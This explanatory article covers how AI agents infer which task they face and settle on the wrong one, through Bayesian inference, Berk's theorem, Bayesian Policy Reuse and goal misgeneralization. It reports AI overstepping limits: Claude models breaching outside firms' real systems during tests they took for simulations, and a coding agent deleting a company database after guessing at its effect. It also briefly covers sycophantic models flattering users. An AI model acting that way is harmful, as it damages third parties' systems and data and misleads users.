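# When an agent misidentifies which task it has been deployed on

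## How an agent infers its task and settles on the wrong one

During cybersecurity tests, several of Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorized access to the real computer systems of outside organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four such incidents. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. *Claude AI breaches three firms during tests* (Moyo, 2026) reports that the models believed they were in simulated environments.

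An AI system trained on many tasks often has to infer which one it now faces. A walking robot isn't told that the floor has turned slippery, and a language model given three worked examples has to infer from them whether to translate or paraphrase. The system infers the task from what it has observed so far and acts accordingly. If it infers the wrong task, it can act with complete competence and still do harm, because every step suits some other task. Researchers have found this failure in simulated robots, physical robots and language models, and the central piece of mathematics for it dates from 1966.

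### Tasks, policies and beliefs

A task consists of what the agent is meant to do and the environment it must do it in. Researchers write it as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state after each action, and a rule for the rewards that follow. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.) Two tasks can differ only in their rewards or only in how the environment responds to the agent's actions. A policy is a rule that maps what the agent has observed to what it does.

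*Meta Reinforcement Learning As Task Inference* (Humplik, Galashov and colleagues, 2019) models an agent that does not know its task by adding a hidden variable w, the identity of the task. The environment draws w once, at the start, from a distribution p(w) and then holds it fixed. The full state is the pair (x, w), where x is the ordinary state, which the agent sees, and w is never visible to it. This makes the problem a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision process whose state is partly hidden.

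The agent's belief is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible values of w. Task inference is the work of revising those probabilities as observations come in, and Bayes' rule gives the exact revision:

b(w) ∝ p(w) × p₀(x₀ | w) × P(r₁, x₁ | x₀, a₀, w) × P(r₂, x₂ | x₁, a₁, w) × …

Here p₀ is the probability of the starting state, and each later factor is the probability that action a would produce the observed reward r and next state x if w were the task. For each task, the agent multiplies its prior probability by these factors, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

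The product omits the probability of the agent's own choices. The agent picks its actions without access to w, so this probability is the same under every task and cancels. Only the consequences of an action are evidence about the task, but some trained agents mistakenly treat their own actions as evidence.

Humplik and colleagues also use the standard result that an agent in a POMDP needs only the current state and its current belief to act as well as possible. This divides the agent into a part that infers and a part that acts, so researchers can ask which part went wrong. In one of their test environments, a rolling robot must visit tiles on a three-by-three grid in a secret order, one of 704 possibilities. It earns a reward each time it completes a longer stretch of the sequence for the first time. Once the robot has found that the order starts in the lower left corner and continues to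 the bottom center, its belief about the third tile narrows to the neighboring tiles, since consecutive tiles always touch.

Nobody can compute the belief exactly except in the simplest problems. Humplik and colleagues trained a neural network to approximate it, using the true task descriptions available to a designer during training. Even with about 600 training sequences, the agents did not fully generalize to the held-out validation sequences. Real systems therefore add approximation error to the problems described below, which arise even when an agent applies Bayes' rule perfectly.

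### Nine signals in ten

Suppose an agent knows two tasks, A and B, each with its own policy, and initially considers them equally likely. At each step, a signal appears with probability 0.2 in task A and 0.6 in task B. The true task, C, needs a third policy, and in it the signal appears with probability 0.9. The agent sees nine signals in ten steps.

Each of the nine signals is three times as probable under B as under A (0.6 against 0.2), so it multiplies the odds in favor of B by 3. The one step without a signal is half as probable under B (0.4 against 0.8), so it multiplies the odds by 0.5. The odds for B over A come to 3⁹ × 0.5, or about 9,800 to 1. The agent assigns B a probability of 99.99 percent and runs B's policy, but its actual task is neither A nor B.

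If C had been on the list with the same prior as the others, the same ten observations would have given it a probability of about 91 percent, because they are nearly ten times as probable under C as under B. But C is not on the list, so its prior is zero, and its probability stays zero whatever the agent observes. Such an agent has a closed task set, meaning a fixed list or family of tasks outside which it can assign no probability.

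More data makes the problem worse. After a hundred steps with ninety signals, the odds for B over A are roughly 10⁴⁰ to 1. These odds correctly measure which listed task predicts the data better, but they are easily mistaken for a measure of whether either task predicts it well. Task B would produce nine or more signals in ten steps less than 5 percent of the time, and the odds don't take this into account. A designer has to add a separate test of whether even the best-fitting task fits the data.

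Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, gives an extreme case of the same point. An agent considers two possible states of the world, one producing mostly the signal a and the other mostly b, each with a fixed amount of noise. The agent only ever sees a. Each observation makes the data less probable under both hypotheses but makes the agent more certain of the first. The agent also becomes more certain that b will appear in future at the noise rate its model specifies for the first state, though no b has appeared yet.

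### Where the belief ends up

Which of the wrong tasks wins depends on a measure of distance called the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a true distribution P over outcomes y and a candidate distribution Q, *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) gives the usual formula:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log( P(y) / Q(y) )

It is the average amount, per observation, by which the truth out-predicts the candidate on data that the truth generates. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. (It is not a distance in the everyday sense, since D(P‖Q) and D(Q‖P) generally differ.)

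With natural logarithms, the divergence from C to B is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. From C to A it is about 1.15. B is therefore closer by 0.92 per observation, or 9.2 over ten observations, and e raised to 9.2 is roughly 9,800, the odds given earlier. Liang derives the general rule that after t observations, the odds between two listed tasks are approximately the prior odds times e raised to t times the gap between their divergences from the truth. With any gap, the odds in favor of the closer task therefore grow without limit as observations accumulate.

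Berk (1966) proved the result behind this in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*. Under certain conditions, as observations accumulate, the agent's belief concentrates within a set that Berk called the asymptotic carrier. When the list of tasks is finite and the observations are independent draws from one distribution, that set contains only the listed tasks with the smallest divergence from the truth. The true task has zero divergence, so the agent settles on it if it is listed. Otherwise, the agent settles on the closest listed task, and its confidence grows in the same way.

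The carrier can contain more than one task, and Berk showed that the agent's belief then need not settle. Suppose an agent considers two tasks, with signal probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75, while the true probability is 0.5, so both tasks are equally far from the truth. Each signal multiplies the odds on the second task by 3 and each absence divides them by 3, so the logarithm of the odds is equally likely to rise or fall by the same amount at every step. After a hundred steps, a typical gap between the number of signals and absences is eight, which gives odds of more than 6,000 to 1 in favor of one task. The agent will be nearly certain most of the time, but over a long enough run it will switch between being nearly certain of one task and nearly certain of the other.

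A longer list of candidate tasks helps only to the extent that it contains something close to the true one. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the result to models with infinitely many parameters and found that belief still gathers near the points that minimize the divergence, at a rate that depends on how rich the family of models is and how much prior probability lies near those points. This can also be very slow. In an example from Liang with three tasks, where the true one is again missing from the agent's list, the two listed candidates have divergences of 0.021 and 0.025 (in base-10 logarithms). The agent will end up certain of the nearer one, but reaching odds of even 100 to 1 takes nearly 600 observations on average.

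Settling on the closest task is often harmless. If a robot has trained on floors of varying slipperiness and meets one that falls between two of them, the policy for the nearest will probably work. This is the argument for optimism about closed task sets, and it seems right when tasks vary smoothly. But Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how similar tasks are in what the agent observes, regardless of which policy earns reward. A company's network and a faithful simulation of it may produce almost identical observations, even though an attack on the real network has enormously different consequences.

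Berk assumed that an agent's actions don't affect what it observes, but an agent in an environment at least partly determines its own data. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) extends Berk's result to this case, showing that belief concentrates on the models that best fit the data produced by the mix of actions the agent has actually taken. An agent that chooses actions using the wrong model therefore produces the data that keep it believing that model.

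In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) apply this loop to language models that flatter their users. In their formal account, the agent's model of the world does not distinguish a user's approval from the correctness of an answer. The agent agrees with the user, receives approval, and takes the approval as confirmation that agreeing was correct. They prove that such behavior can be stable, and they report that experiments on six model families reproduce the predicted patterns. Those experiments measure only behavior, so they don't show whether anything like the assumed world model exists inside the networks.

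### Four ways to the wrong task

Berk's theorem covers one cause of misidentification, which is that the true task is missing from the agent's list. Three other causes can affect an agent even when its list is complete. Distinguishing the four matters because their remedies differ.

If the true task is not on the agent's list of candidates, more observation will not help the agent identify it. The agent must be able to reject every candidate on the list or have a longer list.

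The evidence may also fail to distinguish two tasks. If both assign the same probability to everything the agent will see, each observation multiplies their odds by exactly 1, so the odds stay at their prior value. Liang gives an example. Suppose the agent is unsure which of two states holds and how reliable its signals are. The first state would produce an endless run of the signal a if signals were perfectly reliable, and the second would produce the same run if signals were always inverted. An agent that keeps its probabilities will at least register that it does not know which task it has, but one that must name a single task will choose based on its prior or a tie-breaking rule in its code.

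Sometimes the evidence is good but the agent misreads it, which means that the factors P(r, x | …) in the formula are wrong. Suppose that, of tasks A and B from earlier, A is the true task, but the agent's detector reports a signal in half of the steps where there is none. The detector will then fire with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, exactly the rate for B, and an agent unaware of the fault will become certain of B even though A was on its list. A smaller fault can cause the same error. With these two tasks, the agent settles on B in the long run once the observed rate passes about 0.39, so a false alarm in a quarter of the empty steps is enough. Agents built on language models can misread evidence in a similar way. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026), which catalogs how such agents fail with difficult simulated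 users, lists trust in unverified user reports among the failures. The agent troubleshoots or closes the job based on what the user said about the state of things, when the true state was different.

The remaining cause is stopping too early, which can lead an agent to the wrong task even when it has the right list and reads the evidence correctly. If A is true and B is the only alternative, an agent that decides after one observation will be wrong 20 percent of the time. After ten observations it will be wrong about 12 percent of the time, and after fifty about 0.1 percent. The catalog of agent failures just mentioned describes a "tendency to settle on the first plausible interpretation", and *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) measures one instance of it. Its test scenarios included requests about music or video playing across several devices. In 73 percent of these scenarios, across eight models,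 the agents changed settings on the phone without checking where the content was playing, although they could have found out with a documented action.

Such shortcuts can destroy data. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* describes a coding agent at the company PocketOS that deleted a storage volume. The agent wrote afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, the copy developers use for testing, and that it had not read the provider's documentation on how volumes work across environments. A model's later account of its reasons is weak evidence of what they were, but it is clearer that this agent ran a destructive command without reading the documentation.

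Stopping early can also leave an agent with the wrong task however long it runs. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014), an economic theory paper, analyzes agents whose models are wrong. An agent's beliefs there depend on the divergence between its model and the actual outcomes, weighted by how often it takes each action, so the data don't constrain what it expects from an action it never takes. An agent that has settled on B's policy may run for years without trying the action that would have exposed the mistake.

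### Acting on the single likeliest task

All of this would matter less if agents took into account every task they considered possible, weighted by its probability. Many instead pick the most probable task and run the policy for it. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) shows in a small experiment how this hurts performance, even when the agent's probabilities are sound.

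Ghosh and colleagues used DQN, a standard reinforcement learning method, to train an agent to identify which of ten categories a pictured item of clothing belongs to. A correct guess ends the episode with a reward of 0. After a wrong guess, the agent loses 1 point and must guess again on the same picture, up to a limit of 20 steps. They trained it on 10,000 pictures and then tested it on new ones. On each new picture, the agent either guessed correctly on the first try or repeated the same wrong guess until the episode ended. Two simple variants performed the same in training but did better on the new pictures. One guessed at random after a first miss, and the other tried the labels in order from most to least probable.

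Nothing in training had penalized stubbornness. On the training pictures the agent could learn the right label for each, and an agent that knows the label has no use for a second choice. On a new picture the label is in effect a hidden task variable, because the agent's limited training is compatible with several ways of labeling it. Ghosh and colleagues call the resulting problem an epistemic POMDP: at the start of each episode the environment draws one of the decision processes that the training data leave possible, and the agent must do well without being told which. ("Epistemic" because what hides the task is the agent's ignorance. The picture itself determines the label.)

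As an invented example, suppose two agents accurately put the probabilities at 60 percent shirt, 30 percent coat and 10 percent dress, and both guess "shirt" first. The agent that commits to "shirt" is wrong 40 percent of the time and loses all 20 points each time it is wrong, for an average loss of 8. The agent that uses elimination loses 1 point when the answer is coat and 2 when it is dress, for an average loss of 0.5.

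An agent that doesn't remember its earlier guesses can't rule out labels it has already tried, but it can still do better than guessing the same label every time. Ghosh and colleagues prove that it does best by guessing at random, choosing each label with a chance proportional to the square root of its probability. With the numbers above, and ignoring the time limit, this loses about 1.7 points on average, compared with 2 if the agent chose labels in proportion to the probabilities themselves.

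In the picture game, a wrong guess does little harm and the agent can try again. Committing to the most likely task is even harder to justify when a mistake does more harm. In a second construction by Ghosh and colleagues, an action called "switch" earns 1 point per step in one task and loses c points in another, while "stay" always earns nothing. Suppose the agent is 99 percent sure it faces the first task, and c is 200. Always switching is the best policy for that task, but it loses about 1 point per step on average. With a large enough c, this policy loses points on average at any level of confidence short of certainty.

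The best action when the task is uncertain may even be one that isn't best in any of the candidate tasks. Suppose there are two equally likely tasks and an agent can either stay put or switch in one of two ways. One switch earns 1 point in the first task and loses 2 in the second, and the other does the reverse. An agent that knew the task would always switch, but one that doesn't know and has no memory to learn from should stay put. So an agent that stores one good policy per task and chooses among them may not have stored the right behavior.

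Ghosh and colleagues turned the idea into a method that trains four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels, penalizes each for departing from the group, and keeps available any action that at least one of them favors. On four video games with 200 training levels each, the method clearly beat a standard algorithm on new levels in three and matched it in the fourth. They call their method a crude approximation. Like every method of this kind, it protects only against the uncertainty that the agent's belief contains. In the example of the nine signals, the agent assigns B a probability of 99.99 percent and C a probability of zero, so weighing A against B will not reveal whether the losses under C are large.

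### Goal misgeneralization

A related failure, goal misgeneralization, looks much the same from outside. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level as skillfully as before. Training had rewarded only reaching the coin, but the agent had learned to go right, which during training had always led to the coin. In goal misgeneralization, training gives correct feedback and the agent keeps its capabilities in a new environment, but it uses them to pursue a goal that merely coincided with the intended one.

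Treating inference and action as separate parts of the agent helps distinguish the two failures. If the agent would behave well once given the correct belief about its task, it had misidentified the task. If its behavior would not change, training has instilled the wrong goal. The coin agent's behavior would presumably not change, since it had only ever had one task and had nothing to infer. The two failures have different remedies. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the coin agent's problem. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training agents to minimize the worst-case shortfall from the best achievable reward, because maximizing average reward can still allow the wrong goal. The new objective provably rules this out, but current training methods only sometimes find policies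 that achieve this minimum.

The test is hard to apply when one network both infers the task and acts on it, because there is no separate belief to replace. Some cases also fall on both sides of the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that must visit colored spheres in an order that changes between episodes. In training, the agent learned to follow a partner that knew the order. The researchers then paired it with a partner that always took a wrong order. The agent followed that partner too and kept receiving penalties, though it observed its past rewards and could have used them to notice the error.

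Shah and colleagues class this as a wrong goal, "follow the partner" instead of "visit the spheres in the right order". But it is equally natural to call it bad task inference. The order is a hidden task variable in Humplik and colleagues' sense, and the agent settles on the wrong value because it treats the partner's path as evidence but ignores the penalties. Shah and colleagues count any goal consistent with the agent's behavior as its goal, whether or not the network represents one internally. Their definition therefore doesn't settle which description is right, and many misidentifications also qualify as goal misgeneralizations under it.

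The distinction is hardest to draw with language models that infer their task from examples in the prompt. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues in which it had to evaluate expressions such as j + o − 6 after asking the user for the unknown values. Every sample had exactly two unknowns. When given 6 + 2, which has none, the model asked "What's 6?" before giving the answer. The prompt included an instruction to provide the value once all the variables were known, but the ten examples fitted another task equally well, which was to always ask at least one question first. No training took place between the examples and the mistake, so the error arose when the model worked out what the task was.

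## Choosing a stored policy: Bayesian Policy Reuse

Inference and action are easiest to tell apart in an agent that stores a separate policy for each task it has learned, because its designer can check which task the agent inferred and which policy it ran as a result. The stored policies form a policy library, and the agent must choose from it without being told which task it faces.

Early work used such libraries to speed up learning. Fernández and Veloso, in *Probabilistic Policy Reuse in a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2006), simulated a robot in an office of 24 by 21 cells, where tasks differed only in the location of the goal. In each episode the robot began by following an old policy and gradually switched to the one it was learning. When the old policy's goal was in the same room as the new one, the robot's average reward passed 0.15 within 100 episodes. When the old policy was for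 a very different task, the average reward stayed below 0.05, which was worse than learning from scratch.

The robot could also learn for itself which old policy helped. It kept a running average Wⱼ of the reward each policy j earned and chose policy j with probability proportional to e raised to a multiple of Wⱼ. The options included the new policy it was still learning, so when every stored policy was unsuitable, the robot chose the new one more and more often and did about as well as a simple learner with no library. But this shift takes time, and these experiments ran for 2,000 episodes per task.

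### The parts of the method

*Bayesian Policy Reuse* (Rosman, Hawasly and Ramamoorthy, 2015) is about agents that have no time to learn, such as a museum's information kiosk that has to adjust to a visitor before the visitor gives up and leaves. The agent gets a few episodes on an unknown task and runs one stored policy throughout each episode.

The agent groups tasks into types instead of tracking each one separately. Two tasks belong to the same type if, for each policy in the library, the rewards it earns on them differ by at most a small amount ε. This keeps the list short, but the types depend on which policies are in the library, so two tasks that need quite different treatment count as one type if each stored policy does about as badly on one as on the other.

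The agent stores two probability distributions for each pair of a task type τ and a policy π. The performance model, P(U | τ, π), gives the total reward U that the policy is likely to earn. The observation model, P(σ | τ, π), gives the signal σ that the agent is likely to receive while running the policy, where a signal is any information correlated with performance. The agent learns both models before deployment by running every policy in the library on sample tasks labeled by type.

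On a new task, the agent starts with a prior belief β(τ) over the types. After each episode, it applies Bayes' rule, multiplying its belief in each type by the probability P(σ | τ, π) of the signal it received and then rescaling so that the beliefs sum to 1 over the known types. The agent therefore treats the task set as closed.

Rosman and colleagues score the agent by its regret, which is the reward of the best policy in the library for the task minus the reward of the policy the agent chose. Regret is a fair measure of how well the agent chooses, but it can hide a bad library, since an agent whose library has no suitable policy can still have a regret of zero.

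### Three golf shots

"Bayesian Policy Reuse" gives the example of a robot golfer that can't measure the distance to the hole. Its four clubs are its policies. The 3-wood sends the ball 215 yards on average, the 3-iron 180, the 6-iron 150 and the 9-iron 115, with standard deviations between 4.4 and 8 yards. The robot has practiced on holes of 110, 150, 170 and 220 yards, which are its task types. After each shot it learns only a rough category, such as "between 20 and 50 yards too far".

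The real hole is 179 yards away. The robot starts with the 3-wood and overshoots by 35 yards, which falls in the 20-to-50-yard category. On a 170-yard hole, the 3-wood lands 45 yards too far on average, and a normal distribution with the published mean and spread gives a 73 percent chance of landing in that category. The chance is 3 percent on a 150-yard hole, 0.09 percent on a 220-yard hole, and practically zero on a 110-yard hole. From equal priors, the belief in 170 yards rises to 0.733 / (0.733 + 0.030 + 0.0009), or about 96 percent.

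The 3-iron is the best club for 170 yards, and the shot with it overshoots the hole by 13 yards. An overshoot of 5 to 20 yards has a probability of 0.67 on the 170-yard hole and 0.08 on the 150-yard hole. The third shot, with the same club, stops within 5 yards of the hole.

| Known hole | Before | After shot 1 | After shot 2 | After shot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 yards | 25% | ~0 | ~0 | ~0 |
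| 150 yards | 25% | 4.0% | 0.5% | 0.0006% |
| 170 yards | 25% | 95.9% | 99.5% | 99.999% |
| 220 yards | 25% | 0.1% | ~0 | ~0 |

(The robot in the paper used distributions estimated from practice shots, so its beliefs differed slightly from these, but it chose the same clubs.)

The robot is now certain that the hole is 170 yards away, but it is actually 179 yards away. The error does no harm because the 3-iron is the best club for both distances. Over 100 random holes between 120 and 220 yards, the robot's second shot came within 10 to 15 yards of the target on average. The method relies on tasks varying smoothly, so that a policy that works well on one task also works well on similar ones.

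### Rules for choosing the next policy

A policy that earns a high reward now may reveal little about the task, so the agent has to balance earning reward against learning which task it faces. The greedy rule ignores what a policy would reveal and picks the one with the highest expected reward under the belief, Σ β(τ) E[U | τ, π]. This improves on running the policy for the most likely task type. Rosman and colleagues add exploration in several ways. The ε-greedy rule picks a policy at random in a fixed share of episodes. Belief sampling draws a task type from the belief and runs the best policy for that type.

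Their other rules give each policy a score. Let Ū be the highest expected reward that any policy offers under the current belief. Probability of improvement sets a target U⁺ above Ū and picks the policy most likely to hit it, by maximizing Σ β(τ) P(U⁺ | τ, π). The result depends heavily on the target, and there is no obvious way to set one. Expected improvement avoids the choice by integrating over all targets above Ū, which reduces to maximizing

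Σ β(τ) [1 − F(Ū | τ, π)]

where F is the probability that the reward falls at or below Ū. (Despite the name, this formula measures the chance of an improvement and ignores its size.)

The entropy-based rule directly favors policies that are expected to reduce uncertainty about the task type. It picks the policy with the highest expected reward minus κ times the entropy expected after running it, where the constant κ sets how much uncertainty counts against a policy. Entropy, −Σ β(τ) log β(τ), is zero when the agent is certain of one type and largest when all types are equally likely. The last rule, the knowledge gradient, estimates how much the next signal would raise the reward of the best available choice and multiplies this by the number of episodes left.

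Rosman and colleagues compared six rules in a simulated wildlife reserve of 26 by 26 cells. In each episode, a base station sent a drone to look for poachers at one of 68 locations, each with its own stored policy. The drone returned a noisy score that was higher the closer it had been to the poachers. The score was useful only if the poachers were within three cells of an ordinary location or within fifteen cells of one of four hilltops.

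Averaged over ten random tasks, expected improvement settled fastest. The entropy rule, the knowledge gradient and belief sampling took about 15 episodes to settle, roughly a quarter of the number needed to try every location. Probability of improvement and ε-greedy had not settled after 50 episodes. In a separate comparison on 50 tasks, expected improvement also beat UCB1, a standard algorithm that keeps a running score for each option. After each flight, UCB1 updates its score for only the policy it used, whereas the Bayesian agent updates its estimates for all 68.

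### When the true task is missing

That advantage depends on the list of types. Rosman and colleagues assume, as they note in a footnote, that the environment is benign and that the agent trains enough to meet the necessary types. An invented variation on the golf example, in which the golfer never trains on the 170-yard hole, shows what happens when a type is missing. It assumes that the categories for short shots mirror those for long ones. The golfer still has the same clubs and the real hole is still 179 yards away, so the 3-iron would on average leave the ball about 6 yards from it.

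The first shot with the 3-wood again goes 35 yards too far. Of the holes left on the list, the 150-yard one makes this result most likely, with a probability of 0.03 compared with 0.0009 for the 220-yard one. The robot's belief that it is playing the 150-yard hole rises to 97 percent, so it chooses the 6-iron, and the ball stops about 29 yards short.

This result should be a warning, because it is rare on both known holes. The 6-iron would fall 20 to 50 yards short only about once in 2,300 shots on a 150-yard hole, and equally rarely on a 220-yard hole, where it usually falls much shorter. Because the two probabilities are equal, they cancel, and the belief in 150 yards stays at 97 percent. The robot plays the 6-iron again and gets the same result. The last two shots together have a probability of about one in five million on either known hole, but the belief still hasn't changed. Eventually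 a shot lands less than 20 yards short, as about one in fifteen will. That is common on a 150-yard hole and practically impossible on a 220-yard one, so the robot becomes certain of 150. Berk's theorem predicts this concentration on the nearest listed task.

Exploration does little to help. Belief sampling never tries the 3-iron, because it is not the best club for any hole on the list. An ε-greedy robot will eventually try it, and about half the time the ball will stop within 5 yards of the hole. But that result is several hundred times more probable on a 150-yard hole than on a 220-yard one, so the robot becomes more certain and goes back to the 6-iron. It computes expected rewards from its belief and what it learned in training, without tracking how each club has done on this hole. UCB1 does track each club's results, and would eventually find the 3-iron.

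Rosman and colleagues tested incomplete libraries. They gave the agent a random subset of the 68 surveillance tasks, drew the new task from the full set, and repeated this 200 times for each combination of library size and number of episodes. Regret fell with a larger library and with more episodes. The tasks' locations lie close together on a grid, which favors an agent that settles for a neighboring task's policy.

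### What the signal can tell apart

Having a type on the list still doesn't help if the agent's signal can't distinguish it from the others. The most detailed signal Rosman and colleagues consider is the full record of states, actions and next states. A coarser one is the reward at each step, and the coarsest is the total reward for the episode. A drone can detect a crosswind from its drift, even when it completes the route and earns its usual reward.

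"Bayesian Policy Reuse" compared full transition records, step rewards and total reward in a simulated bank phone service that had to find out which of 20 language models suited a caller. A caller whom the system failed to understand became frustrated, then annoyed, then angry, and might hang up at any point. The total reward was 10 for a resolved call and −3 for any other, regardless of how the call had gone wrong. Over 1,000 calls, the full record gave the lowest regret, followed by step rewards and then total reward. All three eventually reached zero regret, in a test where every caller's preferred model was in the library. Full records take more storage and training data, because the agent must learn a distribution over transitions for every task type and policy.

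Total reward can be much less informative than in the phone test. *A Deep Bayesian Policy Reuse Approach Against Non-Stationary Agents* (Zheng, Meng and colleagues, 2018) describes a game in which two players earn something only if their policies match. If the partner has five equally likely policies and the agent picks the wrong response, the reward is zero whichever of the other four policies the partner is using. The agent can rule out only one policy and has to guess again among four. Watching which way the partner walked might have identified its policy at once.

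### Opponents who switch

In games, the hidden task is often another player's strategy, which can change during play. Hernandez-Leal, Taylor and colleagues (2016) adapted Bayesian Policy Reuse to this case in *Identifying and Tracking Switching, Non-Stationary Opponents* and called the result BPR+. They tested it in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 4 and the other player earns 0.

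The opponent used one of three strategies. Tit-for-Tat copies the agent's previous move, Bully always defects, and Pavlov cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round. BPR+ stores a best response to each strategy and keeps the probability it assigns to each slightly above zero, so that the probability can rise again if the opponent switches to that strategy. When an opponent changed from Tit-for-Tat to Bully, BPR+ detected the change within three rounds.

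A switch from Bully to Tit-for-Tat is harder to detect than the reverse. Against Bully the best response is to defect every time, and Tit-for-Tat answers constant defection with constant defection. The agent therefore sees what it saw before, keeps earning 1 point a round, and never finds out that it could be earning 3. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues call this shadowing. A more detailed signal would not help, because the full record is the same under both strategies unless the agent tries a different action. They therefore had the agent keep experimenting even after its belief had settled, and more so when rewards were low. Over 100 rounds with a switch from Bully to Tit-for-Tat halfway, this raised the average reward from 0.99 to 1.67. A player who knew the strategies would have averaged 2. Against the other switching opponents, experimenting did not improve the average reward and lowered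 it by up to 0.05 points a round.

BPR+ also has a way out of the closed list. For each known strategy τ, it computes how probable the recent rewards were under that strategy and averages over the last n rounds:

p̂(τ) = (1/n) Σ P(rᵢ | τ, π)

If this average is below a threshold ρ for every known strategy, the agent concludes that the opponent is new. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues used n = 7 and ρ = 0.8. The test uses the probabilities before Bayes' rule rescales them. In the golfer's case, the rescaling hid the warning that two shots each had a probability of 0.0004 under the best explanation. With this test, those shots would stand out immediately.

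Once the agent detects an unfamiliar strategy, it explores to learn how the opponent responds to each situation and computes a best response. It then works out how its old policies would do against the new strategy and how the new policy would do against the old strategies, and adds the results to its models. In one experiment, BPR+ knew Tit-for-Tat and Pavlov, and the opponent switched to Bully at round 100. The agent's beliefs and rewards began to oscillate, and it had a best response by about round 160. When the opponent returned to Bully at round 300, the agent needed only about three rounds to return to that best response.

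*A Bayesian Approach for Learning and Tracking Switching, Non-Stationary Opponents* (Hernandez-Leal, Rosman and colleagues, 2016) reports results for BPR+ with and without initial knowledge of the opponent's strategies. Without any initial knowledge, against an opponent that switched at random every 200 rounds, BPR+ averaged 2.17 points and an all-knowing player averaged 2.32. BPR+ averaged 2.24 when it knew the strategies from the start, but the all-knowing player also did better in that condition, at 2.53, so the difference between BPR+'s two averages doesn't measure how much prior knowledge helped.

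### The price of a false alarm

Neither paper measures how often BPR+ mistakes a known opponent for a new one. In the Bully experiment, the learning phase took about fifty rounds. Random play against Tit-for-Tat earns 2 points a round instead of 3, so an agent that made this mistake there and explored at random throughout a learning phase of that length would lose about 50 points. The mistake could also have a lasting effect if the opponent switches strategies during the learning phase, which Hernandez-Leal and colleagues assume it does not. The agent would then learn a blend of two strategies, store it as a third, and consider it a candidate from then on.

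How often this happens depends on the threshold, and a threshold that suits one domain can fail badly in another. In the prisoner's dilemma, a fixed strategy produces highly predictable rewards, so the correct model gives them a high probability. Golf is noisier. With the 3-iron on a hole of exactly 170 yards, even the most common category of result has a probability of only 0.67 under the correct type. The average probability over seven shots therefore can't reach 0.8, and with Hernandez-Leal and colleagues' settings the robot would declare practically every 170-yard hole new. A designer has to set the threshold according to how much results vary within the known tasks, but if it is low enough to allow for noise, the agent will also mistake some unfamiliar tasks for known ones.

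### Deep BPR+

BPR+ stores its policies as tables, which limits it to small games. Zheng and colleagues replaced the tables with neural networks in Deep BPR+, and also used the opponent's moves as evidence of which opponent the agent faces. The agent trains a network to imitate the opponent's recent moves, then measures the Kullback-Leibler divergence between this network and a stored model of each known opponent. It multiplies its usual belief in each opponent by a weight inversely proportional to that opponent's divergence. With divergences of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, three known opponents would get weights of 69, 17 and 14 percent.

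In tests on two cooperative grid games and a small soccer game, the agent faced players with five or six policies. It identified the other player's current policy more accurately than BPR+ did, and the gap widened when the other player switched more often. BPR+ sometimes had to try one response after another, and the other player could switch again before BPR+ found the right response.

But the new evidence helps only in choosing among known opponents. If the divergences were 5, 20 and 25, the weights would be the same, though the opponent would now resemble none of the known opponents. Deep BPR+ still detects new opponents with the BPR+ test, applied to the total reward per episode. The test will miss an unfamiliar opponent that produces familiar rewards, even if the agent's own imitation network has recorded moves unlike any before.

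When the test raises an alarm, Deep BPR+ learns faster than its predecessor. It merges its stored policies into one network with shared image-processing layers and a separate output layer for each opponent. To learn a new response, it keeps the shared layers and starts with a new output layer. Zheng and colleagues compared this with starting from the image layers of a single old policy. That sometimes worked equally well, but a badly chosen policy sent the agent exploring in the wrong direction, as had happened with the office robot in 2006. Plain Bayesian Policy Reuse, which can't add to its library, did poorly against unknown opponents in all three games. *Towards Efficient Detection and Optimal Response against Sophisticated Opponents* (2018) found a similar result with other algorithms: BPR+ and a new method learned to beat a strategy that first appeared in the 200th episode, while an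 algorithm restricted to its known library failed.

### Policy libraries in 2025 and 2026

Some methods still use a fixed list of opponents. *Hierarchical Belief Modeling for Zero-Shot Opponent Adaptation in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Navigation* (2026) classifies opponents as aggressive, defensive, territorial or economic and mixes four policies in proportion to the belief in each type. Mixing hedges against confusing one style with another, but the method can only represent a fifth style as a blend of these four.

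Other recent work suggests that an agent may do better without trying to identify the task. In *Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games*, Kalanther, Bharvirkar and colleagues (2026) simulated two pursuers chasing an evader of unknown skill level. The pursuers had nine stored policies, each trained against one level. One system estimated the evader's level at every step and ran the matching policy. A second system learned by reinforcement which policy to run, with no reward for getting the level right. It earned 11.2 percent more than the best version of the first system.

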